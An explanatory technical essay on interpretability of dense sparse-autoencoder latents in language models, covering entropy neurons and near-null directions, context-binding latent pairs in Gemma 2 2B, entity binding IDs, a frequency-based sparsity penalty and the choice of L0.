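Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and at most 1.10 nats with three tokens. The ranking of the tokens by probability stays the same, so the model becomes less confident without changing its best guess.

This can help because the training loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Halving the logits raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if A is correct and lowers it from 2.14 to 1.41 if B is correct. A model that tends to be overconfident in some situation therefore lowers its average loss by adding length there, using a single direction instead of adjusting every token's logit.

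### Dark directions and entropy neurons

Researchers find the near-null directions using the singular value decomposition of W_U, which gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each direction has a singular value that measures how much W_U scales a vector along it. The directions with the smallest singular values have the least effect on the logits.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the bottom 5% of these directions in Llama 2 models and called them dark. They turned out mainly to support attention sinks, though the initial guess was that a model might use them to carry long-range information without disturbing its next prediction. Keeping them was also surprisingly important for the model's loss. When they were kept, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model raised its loss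 only from 2.47 to 2.74.

The link to confidence came from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper started from neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that earlier work had named entropy neurons. These neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits. Training usually penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if the neurons did nothing. The six neurons examined in the paper write almost entirely to the bottom dozen or so of GPT-2's 768 directions.

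They then fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss in two ways. One measurement let the normalisation step adjust to the vector's new length. The other froze the scaling factor at its original value, which left only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

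Rescaling explained about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia models and in Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. We might therefore expect the mechanism to be weaker or more mixed in Gemma 2 2B.

The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small is especially active on repeated text, where the model becomes very confident because it can copy what came before. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100-token passages and stopped the neuron from rising above its usual level during the second copy. Entropy fell by up to 70% on these passages and by up to 20% on phrases that repeat naturally in web text. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong, as in the example with tokens A and B.

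### Latents 13748 and 14325

Sun and colleagues suspected that some dense latents exist to reconstruct the near-null directions. For each latent in the layer 25 SAE, they measured the share of its encoder vector w that lies along the ten directions with the smallest singular values:

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert V^{\top} w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The columns of V are the ten directions. α is below 0.2 for 99.6% of the 16,384 latents. Sun and colleagues call the remaining 65 or so "nullspace latents". Three quarters of these are dense, compared with fewer than 1% of latents in the whole dictionary. These dense nullspace latents make up 40% of all the dense latents at this layer.

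The name "nullspace" is slightly too strong, because a latent can pass the test and still read mostly from the rest of the residual stream. An α of 0.2 means that only 4% of the encoder vector's squared length lies along the ten near-null directions. A random direction would have an α of about 0.07, so these latents are still clearly more aligned with the near-null directions than expected by chance.

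Latents 13748 and 14325 are an antipodal pair in this group, and their combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that two opposite latents are also the best solution in theory for a simple SAE trained on a single dense number, while one latent is enough if the number is usually zero.

The meaning of each latent in the pair is less clear. Because z affects the logits only through its length, a signal centred on zero would flatten the prediction when it was large in either direction, and both latents would mean "less confident". But the direction may also carry a large constant, with the latents representing deviations from it. One latent would then mean "less confident" and the other "more confident". This second possibility is plausible because Sun and colleagues found a group of very dense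 latents across layers that align with b_dec, the constant term in the SAE's reconstruction.

A correlation with entropy could arise without the model using the direction at all, so they also intervened. They took the latents with α above 0.3, one from each antipodal pair, and replaced the activation's component along the decoder direction d with the constant from b_dec:

$$x' = x + (d\cdot b_{dec} - d\cdot x)\,d$$

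Here d is a unit vector, and the ablation removes only the token-to-token variation along d. On 10,000 tokens of web text, some of these ablations changed the entropy far more than ablating any of 50 randomly chosen latents typically did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Ablating its direction lowered the entropy, so the direction normally makes the model less confident. Freezing the RMSNorm factor during the ablation made the effect much smaller.

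The 50 random latents are a weak control because almost all of them must have been sparse, as in the retraining experiment. Dense alphabet latents from the same layer would have been a stronger control. The frozen run is more convincing because it removes the same direction on the same tokens and differs only in whether the vector's length can have an effect. Some effect remained, as expected for a direction that is only partly near-null.

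This makes latent 14325 one of the few dense latents with direct evidence that the model uses its direction. By contrast, the interventions on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku acted on whole subspaces. The SAE may still have divided a larger confidence subspace arbitrarily, since any near-null direction adds length equally well. The disproportionately large effect of a single direction counts against this, but a better test would be to retrain the SAE with a new seed and look for the same pair.

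Describing these latents as regulating "confidence" also relies partly on evidence from neurons. Sun and colleagues report changes in entropy, but not how often the ablation changed the model's top prediction or whether its probabilities became less accurate. Stolfo and colleagues showed that, for neurons, entropy can change a lot while the top prediction rarely changes.

### Why the usual labels miss it

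The model's uncertainty about the next token is easy to understand but hard to spot from the usual sources of labels. It can be high after "the", in the middle of a surname or at the start of a line of code. The example texts show these tokens without the model's probabilities, so they look unrelated to a labeller. As with the line-counting latents, the pattern is easy to see only after someone has measured the right quantity, here the entropy at each token.

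The tokens that nullspace latents promote do not help explain them either. They are typically under-trained tokens, which rarely or never appeared in the training data. This is probably because a direction can be near-null only if W_U responds weakly to it for almost every token, so the few exceptions tend to be tokens whose weights hardly changed in training. Sorting tokens by effect always produces a top ten, even when every effect is tiny, so a list of promoted tokens should include the effect sizes. For these latents, small effect sizes would have been a useful clue.

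### Nullspace latents with no effect on entropy

Ablating other latents in the group had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track the attention sink signal, which Cancedda had found in the same kind of directions. The signal seems unlikely to be useful to the model at layer 25, because no later attention layer can use it, but a remnant could still be there for the SAE to reconstruct.

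The ablation may also have missed some functions. The lengths of perpendicular vectors combine through their squares, so adding a perpendicular component of length 1 to a vector of length 20 increases its length by only about 0.1%. A latent could follow a real signal that is too weak to change the entropy much. The ablation also uses a constant instead of zero as the replacement value, so it cannot detect the effect of a direction that has a large but steady value on every token.

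These latents remain unexplained, but they count toward the 40% figure for this layer because their α is above 0.2. Much of that figure therefore describes the latents' directions, and the evidence for their function covers only a few of them.

### Tests of the mechanism in other models

Later studies have tested the mechanism using neurons rather than SAE latents. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested whether it depends on normalisation by retraining GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling factor in place of LayerNorm, their normalisation step. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons were the top entropy neurons before and after retraining. Ablating them increased the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats compared with 2.86 in the original.

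The neurons lost their effect completely without LayerNorm, as the mechanism predicts. But losing LayerNorm doesn't explain all of the results. The neurons also had less effect in a control model that was retrained the same way but kept its LayerNorm, and the researchers suspect that other changes contributed to the overconfidence.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) tested entropy neurons in models that answer questions about a supplied passage. In three open models, ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed it very little. The paper also found that the attention heads that copy from the passage make the model more confident but also activate neurons that make it less confident. A correct answer copied from the passage can therefore look more uncertain than it should.

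In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) report entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia 1.4B as well. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons can have smaller output weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights, the pattern seen in GPT-2, could miss them. The size of the near-null space is partly a matter of judgement. Tighidet and colleagues count 40 near-null directions in GPT-2, whereas Stolfo and colleagues used 12.

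In their main experiment, Tighidet and colleagues gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. Ablating the entropy neurons changed whether the model relied on the statement, on its own knowledge or on neither in only 0.1 to 1% of cases. In Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, this was still a larger effect than ablating almost any of 100 random sets of neurons had. The researchers conclude that the neurons suppress copying from the context. The small effect also fits a simpler explanation, that the neurons mostly rescale the logits and change the top answer only when two candidates are close.

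Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. Training a model further to act as an assistant often makes it more or less confident, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after this training. Stolfo and colleagues also found a second type of neuron that regulates confidence by moving the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. These neurons act on the logits directly, so a latent that tracked them would not need to lie near the null directions.

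## Latents whose meaning changes from text to text in Gemma 2 2B

Some dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B seem to change meaning from one document to the next. Sun and colleagues call them context-binding latents. Their main example is a pair from layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009, whose directions are nearly opposite. In one text, 7541 fires on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Most latents that people can name keep the same meaning across texts; a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, fires on the bridge whatever the text is about.

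### Long runs and two kinds of label

Context-binding latents stay active for long stretches. Sun and colleagues measured this by dividing a latent's average run of consecutive active tokens by 1/(1 − f), the average run expected if it fired at random with the same frequency f. A latent that fires at random on 30% of tokens would have runs of about 1.4 tokens on average, so a latent with the same frequency and an average run of ten tokens would score 7. The active latent in a pair often changes when the text moves to a new topic or entity.

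Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, a Google model, labeled latent 7541 from five activating examples at a time. When all five came from the same text, its labels were specific, naming the band Greta Van Fleet, the *Beautiful Creatures* books, trauma in children or totalitarian ideologies. Its labels for examples from different texts were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

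Seven of the ten vague labels contain the word "specific", as in references to specific named entities within a larger domain. The word might be a weak sign of a property that latent 7541 tracks in every text, or it might be what a labelling model writes whenever five snippets have nothing in common. Labelling randomly chosen snippets would show which explanation is right.

The detailed labels are weaker evidence than they look, because five extracts from an article about a band will probably all concern the band, whichever latent was used to select them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that labels for any SAE latent may overfit the text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that even random directions in a model can appear meaningful. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the ten sentences that most activated each of several neurons and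 random directions in BERT, an early Google language model. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. But the patterns depended on the text collection. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in text from Quora and to historical events in text from Wikipedia.

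Their explanation is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each collection fills its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore form a cluster of related sentences, and this cluster differs between collections. A single article covers a much narrower range of language than Quora or Wikipedia, so a random direction in Gemma might also look like a latent whose meaning changes from text to text.

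### Steering towards one passage or the other

Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. For each pair of latents:

1. They took a text of at least 400 tokens from RedPajama, a large public collection, and cut it off after a line break. Gemma 2 2B then continued the text without steering.
2. They collected the phrases in that text on which each latent had fired for at least five tokens in a row.
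3. They removed the pair's subspace at the last token and added the direction of one latent, at twice the activation it had reached earlier in the text. Gemma wrote one continuation steered towards each latent.
4. Gemini compared each continuation with the two sets of phrases and decided which set it resembled more, or answered "unclear".

The unsteered continuation may already favour one of the latents, so the success rate is the share of flips (cases in which steering changed the verdict) that went in the intended direction. Pairs above 75% counted as context-binding. Latents 15275 and 11449 in layer 13 scored 81.5%. In one text, 15275 fires on children's mental health and 11449 on mentions of a podcast. In another, 15275 fires on promotions at Dave & Buster's, an American chain of restaurants and arcades, and 11449 on financial measures. Latents 14906 and 14599 in layer 12 scored 76.5%.

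If the direction of steering made no difference, about half of the flips would be correct. These rates are well above that, but they exclude continuations whose verdict stayed the same. Suppose 200 steered continuations produced 50 flips, of which 40 were correct. The success rate would be 80%, although steering would have changed the verdict as intended in only 20% of the continuations.

Gemini gave "unclear" verdicts much more often when it compared the continuations with phrases from other texts instead of the same text. For 7541 and 2009, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 4.3% to 71.1%. Across eleven of the highest-scoring pairs, the share ranged from 2.4% to 5.1% with phrases from the same text and from 53.1% to 79.8% with phrases from other texts.

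### A register, a nameless property or a mixture

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction may act as a **register**, which in a computer is a small storage slot whose contents change as a program runs. The direction would hold the current topic, so a positive value could stand for the casino in one text and for healthcare in the next. A researcher could easily name the direction's role but would have to work out what its value means in each text.

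The direction could instead represent a fixed abstract property for which people have no word. For example, casino facts and healthcare might both be background, while the search for a buyer and the press conference might both be events in progress. Two texts are far too few to support that guess, but they show how a fixed distinction could seem to change from text to text. Sun and colleagues say they find it difficult to rule out a fixed abstract property.

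They also suspect that some dense latents are **mixtures of sparse features**. As an invented example, suppose a direction combines four ordinary topics with fixed weights of +1 for gambling, +0.8 for medicine, −0.6 for business deals and −0.9 for the media. In the casino text, 7541 would fire on the casino and 2009 on the sale. In the other text, 7541 would fire on healthcare and 2009 on the press conference. This would reproduce the whole pattern without any change of meaning, but no short label describes "gambling and medicine as opposed to business and media".

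Work by Deng and colleagues on the same layer gives some indirect support to the mixture. When they removed the 24-dimensional dense component, a classifier's accuracy at sorting exam questions by topic fell to chance. Such a classifier can only work across many questions if each topic occupies roughly the same place in the activations every time. If the dense component consisted only of registers that are assigned new topics in every text, it should help little with this task. However, removing the component damages the model so badly that the classifier could have failed for other reasons, and nobody has shown how much of latent 7541 lies inside the component.

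### How models keep Alice in Paris and Bob in Bangkok

The register explanation has a well-tested precedent. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages about people and places. One passage puts Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, without naming either city. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to link each name to the right country, which is called binding. The model cannot get these links from facts learned in training, because the passage invents them.

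Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. If k is the number of the pair, the activations for the name e and the country a are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The vectors f represent the name or country itself, and the vectors b represent the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

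They tested this in LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They estimated the difference between the second tag and the first from 500 samples, then used it to exchange the tags of the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the tags on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

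The tags also worked outside the task they came from. In a task with three pairs of names and countries, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the names-and-countries task itself and 33% for guessing. So a direction in a language model can keep the same function while its contents depend entirely on the text.

Later studies describe a more complicated mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which pairs appear, and showed that changing it affects binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found, across nine models and ten tasks, that order is a reliable cue for the first and last items but not for those in the middle, where the models also rely on the identity of the entity in the question or on a more direct pointer to the answer.

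Binding IDs keep several items apart while all of them remain available, whereas the proposed register would mark one topic as current. The experiments also differ. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on the stored names and countries and predicted which wrong answer would follow. Sun and colleagues shifted the last token's activation in a chosen direction, left the earlier tokens unchanged, and say that their results do not prove a binding mechanism.

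### What a direction with a fixed meaning would do

Sun and colleagues count it in favour of binding that steered continuations bring up particular ideas from the text. But even a vague push can produce specific words. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push v on the probability of a concept into three factors:

$$\text{change} \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

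Here J converts a change in the activations into changes in the logits, and r is a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by p, its probability before steering. The first factor measures how much steering changes the logits, and the third measures whether it raises the logits of tokens that express the concept relative to the others.

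The middle factor is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's total probability before steering. It is about 0.03 when P is 0.1% and 0.4 when P is 20%, so with the other factors equal, the same push adds almost 13 times as much probability to the likelier concept. After an article about the sale of a casino, a general push towards "background information" would therefore produce facts about the casino.

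Shafran and Geva tested larger pushes in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gain in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that had been likeliest beforehand. Random directions behaved the same way. (The limit is looser than it sounds. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and 2.5% of that is 6,400, enough to write about many subjects.)

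They also found that the best direction for promoting a concept varies with context. A direction calculated in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept when they moved it to another, and sometimes it suppressed the concept instead of promoting it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes a related distinction between "value-like" latents, which should have similar effects in different contexts, and latents that may contribute coherently without always promoting the same tokens. A latent with the fixed function "return to the earlier subject" would belong to the second group, and its effects would be as specific to the text as those of a register.

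Meanings can also shift within a single text. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a direction that separates factual from non-factual statements can place the same statement on one side at the start of a conversation and on the other at the end. Steering along such a direction also has very different effects at different points. This makes it more plausible that what a direction represents can change, but the evidence comes from directions that researchers had fitted to a named property, not from SAE latents.

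The high rate of "unclear" verdicts with phrases from other texts does little to show which explanation is right. A judge matching a continuation about a casino with phrases about hospitals will often be unsure, regardless of whether the latent is a register, a mixture or an unfamiliar property. The result is mainly evidence against a fixed property that is easy to recognise. The remaining 20 to 47% of verdicts would be more useful. Most of them should agree with the direction of steering if the latent has a fixed meaning, but only about half should if it is a register with arbitrary assignments. Sun and colleagues report the share of unclear verdicts but not how the clear ones divided.

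### Selection, strength and the missing control

Luck in choosing the pairs cannot explain the successful steering. The chart of success rates includes only pairs with at least 40 flips, and if the flips were independent, a pair with no real effect would reach 30 successes in 40 flips only about once in 900 tries. Selection probably exaggerates the best results, though, because a pair with a true success rate of 70% would reach the 75% cutoff in about three out of ten samples of 40 flips.

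Relying on one AI judge, Gemini, casts more doubt on the details than on the basic effect. If Gemini tended to choose one latent's phrases, it would do so whichever way Gemma had been steered, and the errors would pull the success rate towards 50%. A second judge or a sample of human verdicts would still help show whether the continuations return to a topic or just repeat a few of its words.

Sun and colleagues steered at only one strength, but the effect can change with strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength for a latent in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The latent's top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", but at one strength the model replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice. Steering with random directions that distorted the activations equally also did harm. On Qwen3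 1.7B, another small open model, it reduced the variety of words by about a third.

The most important control missing from the Gemma experiment is steering along a random direction. One could collect the phrases at the direction's two extremes in a text, steer both ways, and score the results with the same judge. Neighbouring tokens tend to share a subject, so steering towards the activations of one passage might bring back its subject even if the model never uses the direction to track topics. Without this control, an 80% success rate shows that steering can favour one part of a text over another, but it is weak evidence for a register. A fixed mixture of topics currently explains the same observations with fewer assumptions.

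### Putting the casino and the hospital in one text

An easy first test would be to put casino facts and a passage on healthcare in the same document. Latent 7541 fires on both when they appear in separate texts, so if its meaning is fixed, it should also fire on both when they appear together. A register would need to distinguish the two topics, so 7541 should tend to fire on one and 2009 on the other. Repeating the test with the passages swapped would show whether the latent that fires on a topic depends on the topic's position, as the order-based tags in entity binding do.

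A stronger test would copy the exchange of tags, using a text in which 7541 fires on passage A and 2009 fires on passage B. It would swap the two passages' average values along the latents' shared line at the tokens where they fire, then steer the last token towards 7541. If the model uses the line as a register, it should now return to passage B. If the direction has a fixed meaning, steering should have much the same effect as before.

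| Test | Register | Fixed property without a name | Mixture of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino facts and healthcare in one text | The pair tends to separate them | 7541 fires on both | 7541 fires on both |
| Exchange the stored values, then steer towards 7541 | The model turns to the other passage | Much the same effect as before | Much the same effect as before |
| Predict 7541 in new texts from narrower topic latents | Poor predictions | Poor predictions, unless topics happen to track the property | Good predictions with the same weights |

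Only the last test can distinguish a mixture from a single property. A fixed property could be learnable from examples even if people have no word for it.

Recent work on entity binding offers methods for the exchange. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) subtracts the average activation for one binding ID, adds the average for the other, and counts how often the answer flips. It estimates the averages on half the entities and tests them on the other half, so the result cannot depend on particular words. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the subspaces through which attention heads match a question with the right item, then intervenes on them. Applying this second method to Gemma could show whether any head reads the line shared by 7541 and 2009 to find earlier passages on the current topic.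 The search should cover the whole dense subspace, because *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that training with a new seed divides it into different latents, and a real register need not align with either 7541 or 2009.

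## Google DeepMind's penalty on frequent latents

Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope SAEs behind many of the cases so far. Its interpretability team also found that a modest change to the sparsity penalty largely eliminates dense latents and makes the reconstruction only slightly worse. This result is the strongest evidence that dense latents are artefacts of training.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already found the problem in July 2024, when they compared three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more latents above 10% frequency than Gated SAEs. (A Gated SAE computes which latents are active separately from how strong they are, and its training includes an L1 penalty.) Earlier work at Anthropic had found that very frequent TopK latents tended to be less interpretable. The same was true of JumpReLU latents, though less so in sparser SAEs. With a cutoff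 of 1% instead of 10%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and sometimes considerably more.

A Gated SAE whose two encoder parts share weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, and only the training loss differs. The number of dense latents therefore seems to depend on the loss as well as the language model. But Gated SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately at the same L0, so they may have missed dense variables that the other SAEs captured.

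Dense latents never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, or about 79. But if those 79 fired on 20% of tokens on average, they would contribute about 16 to an L0 of 100, or nearly one in six activations.

### Why L0 ignores the spread of frequencies

A JumpReLU SAE normally pays the same amount, λ, for every active latent on every token. We can add up these payments token by token or latent by latent. For a batch of B tokens and a dictionary of M latents, the average penalty is

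$$\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\lVert f(x_t)\rVert_0 \;=\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i \;=\; \lambda M\bar{p}$$

where ‖f(x_t)‖₀ is the number of latents active on token t, p_i is the activation frequency of latent i, and p̄ is the mean frequency. Only the mean affects the penalty. One latent at 30% costs as much as thirty latents at 1%, so if the frequent latent reduces the reconstruction error more, the SAE will learn it. The argument also applies to TopK SAEs, because k fixes the same total.

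In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed adding a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The two terms are equal when a latent's frequency is p₀. At much lower frequencies, the second term is small and the penalty is close to the usual one. At much higher frequencies, the second term dominates, and doubling a latent's frequency roughly quadruples its penalty. With p₀ at 10%, a latent at 30% has a penalty of 0.3 × (1 + 3) = 1.2, leaving out λ. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same total frequency among latents.

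| Latents | Cost under L0 | Cost with the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at 30% | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 3 at 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 at 3% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 30 at 1% | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A simpler option would be to penalise only the squared frequencies. Their sum is M(p̄² + Var(p)), so for a given mean this would minimise the variance of the frequencies. Smith and colleagues rejected this option because it penalises very rare latents too little. The dictionary would have few frequent latents but also few rare ones, which are often the specific latents that researchers want. Keeping the linear term leaves the penalty on rare latents almost unchanged.

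### Dense latents removed from Gemma 2 9B

To test the penalty, Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They tried two frequency scales, aiming to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. They compared the results with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

The penalty removed the high-frequency end of the histogram without noticeably changing the shape of the rest. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with a standard JumpReLU SAE but compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

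In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested that removing the dense latents might reduce the accuracy of JumpReLU SAEs to that of Gated SAEs, which would mean that the dense latents were the source of their advantage. In that last comparison, however, JumpReLU SAEs seem to have kept most of the advantage without them.

The small increase in squared error is some evidence that the SAE can do without dense latents. It is weaker evidence that the language model can do without their signals, because the increase would also be small if other latents took over the same signals. Squared error is also a poor guide to importance here, as Deng and colleagues found when they removed the dense component from Gemma 2 2B.

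### Why weighting changes the label scores

The team also measured how well automatic labels described the latents. A language model used each label to estimate the latent's highest activation in each of a set of unlabelled passages. The score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

Researchers usually average such scores over the dictionary, so that every latent counts equally. Smith and colleagues also weighted each latent's score s_i by its frequency:

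$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The uniform average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The weighted average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all activations in a text, which is closer to what a researcher sees when reading the latents active on a prompt.

If the 79 dense latents in the earlier example score 0.2 and all the others score 0.7, the uniform average is 0.6997 and the weighted average is about 0.62. Replacing the dense latents with ones that score 0.7 would raise the uniform average by only 0.0003, but the weighted average by 0.08. Smith and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a few latents reconstruct the whole activation vector and the rest of a huge dictionary fires on specific pairs of words. The uniform score would be excellent even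 though the latents responsible for the reconstruction were unintelligible.

The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs were slightly ahead. The weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs, but with the new penalty they started to rise again at high L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this. The new penalty tended to beat the standard one on the weighted measure, while Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

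Weighting by frequency is a sensible way to judge how readable an SAE is, but it amplifies any fault in how dense latents are labelled. A latent that tracks Gemma's confidence or the first letter of the next token can score badly because the labelling model is given the wrong evidence. Replacing it with rarer latents that have clearer labels would improve the weighted average even if the original latent was closer to what Gemma computes.

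### What the penalty can do to a real variable

Smith and colleagues were unsure that the penalty was an improvement. They thought some dense latents might be meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted, and that a better loss might need to distinguish these from pathological ones. They also worried that the penalty might split each dense latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug".

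The penalty table shows that splitting a frequent latent into rarer ones can lower the penalty. If one latent active 30% of the time becomes thirty that are each active 1% of the time, and no two of them are active together, the penalty falls from 1.2 to 0.33 and L0 stays the same. The unchanged histogram is only weak evidence against such splitting. Replacing the 79 dense latents in the earlier example with latents active 1% of the time would take about 1,600 latents, or 1.2% of the dictionary, and an increase of that size would be easy to miss.

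The weighted label scores are a better check, because thirty pieces at 1% have the same total weight as one latent at 30%. The weighted average improved, which suggests that the pieces are easier to label than the original. But the pieces could have clearer labels without being units that the model uses. For example, a latent for content words might split into easily named latents for food, furniture and weather, leaving no latent for the broader category.

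The penalty can also lower a latent's frequency without splitting it. In these SAEs, the sparsity penalty acts directly only on each latent's threshold, and the other weights then adjust to reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose that a model variable follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that an antipodal pair of latents reconstructs it. Switching a latent off when its activation would have been z adds z² to the squared error. Under the L0 penalty this saves λ, so the best threshold is √λ, however often the latent fires. With the quadratic term, it saves

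$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{2p}{p_0}\right)$$

and the best threshold rises with the frequency p. With λ at 0.25, and ignoring any changes in other latents, the results are as follows.

| Penalty | Threshold | Frequency of each latent | Share of the variable's variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 only | 0.50 | 31% | 3% |
| Quadratic term, p₀ = 10% | 1.01 | 16% | 21% |
| Quadratic term, p₀ = 1% | 1.65 | 5% | 56% |

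The variable is the same in all three rows. In the last row, neither latent counts as dense, but the SAE has lost more than half of the variable's variation. This loss can be acceptable. For example, a higher threshold would probably improve GPT-2's first-token latent. But for a variable such as confidence, where moderate values may also matter, the SAE would record only the extremes.

Comparing how well the standard and penalised SAEs reconstruct the dense subspace could help show what happened in Gemma 2 9B. If the penalised SAE did equally well, that would suggest that rarer latents represented the signals instead, while a much worse reconstruction would mean that the SAE had dropped them. Smith and colleagues report no such comparison and did not test the new SAEs on steering or probing. They were shifting away from basic SAE research at the time, partly because simple linear probes had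 beaten SAE latents at detecting harmful requests. They presented the penalty as an idea for others to develop.

A latent's density therefore depends heavily on the loss, and changing the loss can remove it, but that does not make the underlying signal an artefact. Sun and colleagues retrained on activations with the dense subspace removed, and almost no dense latents formed. Their experiment is better evidence on whether the signal is an artefact, because it changed the activations and kept the training method.

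### When L0 itself is wrong

The penalty changes how an SAE distributes a given amount of activity among its latents, but that amount may also be wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, equal to the average number of features active in the language model per token. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together.

Their simplest example has two features at right angles and an SAE that may use only one latent at a time. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of samples and together with feature 2 in another 40%, always with strength 1. With one latent for each feature, the SAE reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, so the average squared error is 0.4. Now turn the first latent towards a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2. The error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and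 0.077 when both are present, and the average falls to

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

The mixed latent matches neither feature, but it reconstructs the data better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a simplified TopK SAE has a similar incentive to mix any number of features whenever k is too low. They also trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 on artificial data from 50 features with a true L0 of 11. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct features under the same limit. All of the trained SAE's latents were mixtures, and those for the most frequent features were particularly distorted.

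At the correct L0, the trained SAE recovered all 50 features, even though about four-fifths of them were present in more than 10% of samples. SAEs can therefore learn dense features in principle, at least when the features are at right angles to each other and sometimes absent. A variable that is never absent is harder to learn, because sparsity then does little to determine the directions of the latents.

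When L0 is too low, a dense variable can leak into many sparse latents. If latents i and j take on shares γ_i and γ_j of the dense direction, and their own directions are orthogonal, their cosine similarity becomes γ_i × γ_j. Two latents with shares of 0.3 would have a similarity of 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the L0 at which the average absolute similarity between decoder directions is lowest. In Gemma 2 2B, the curve has a long, shallow stretch, so they recommend the method mainly for ruling out bad values. At layer 12, they combined it with tests of how well small groups of latents detect known concepts, and estimated the right L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

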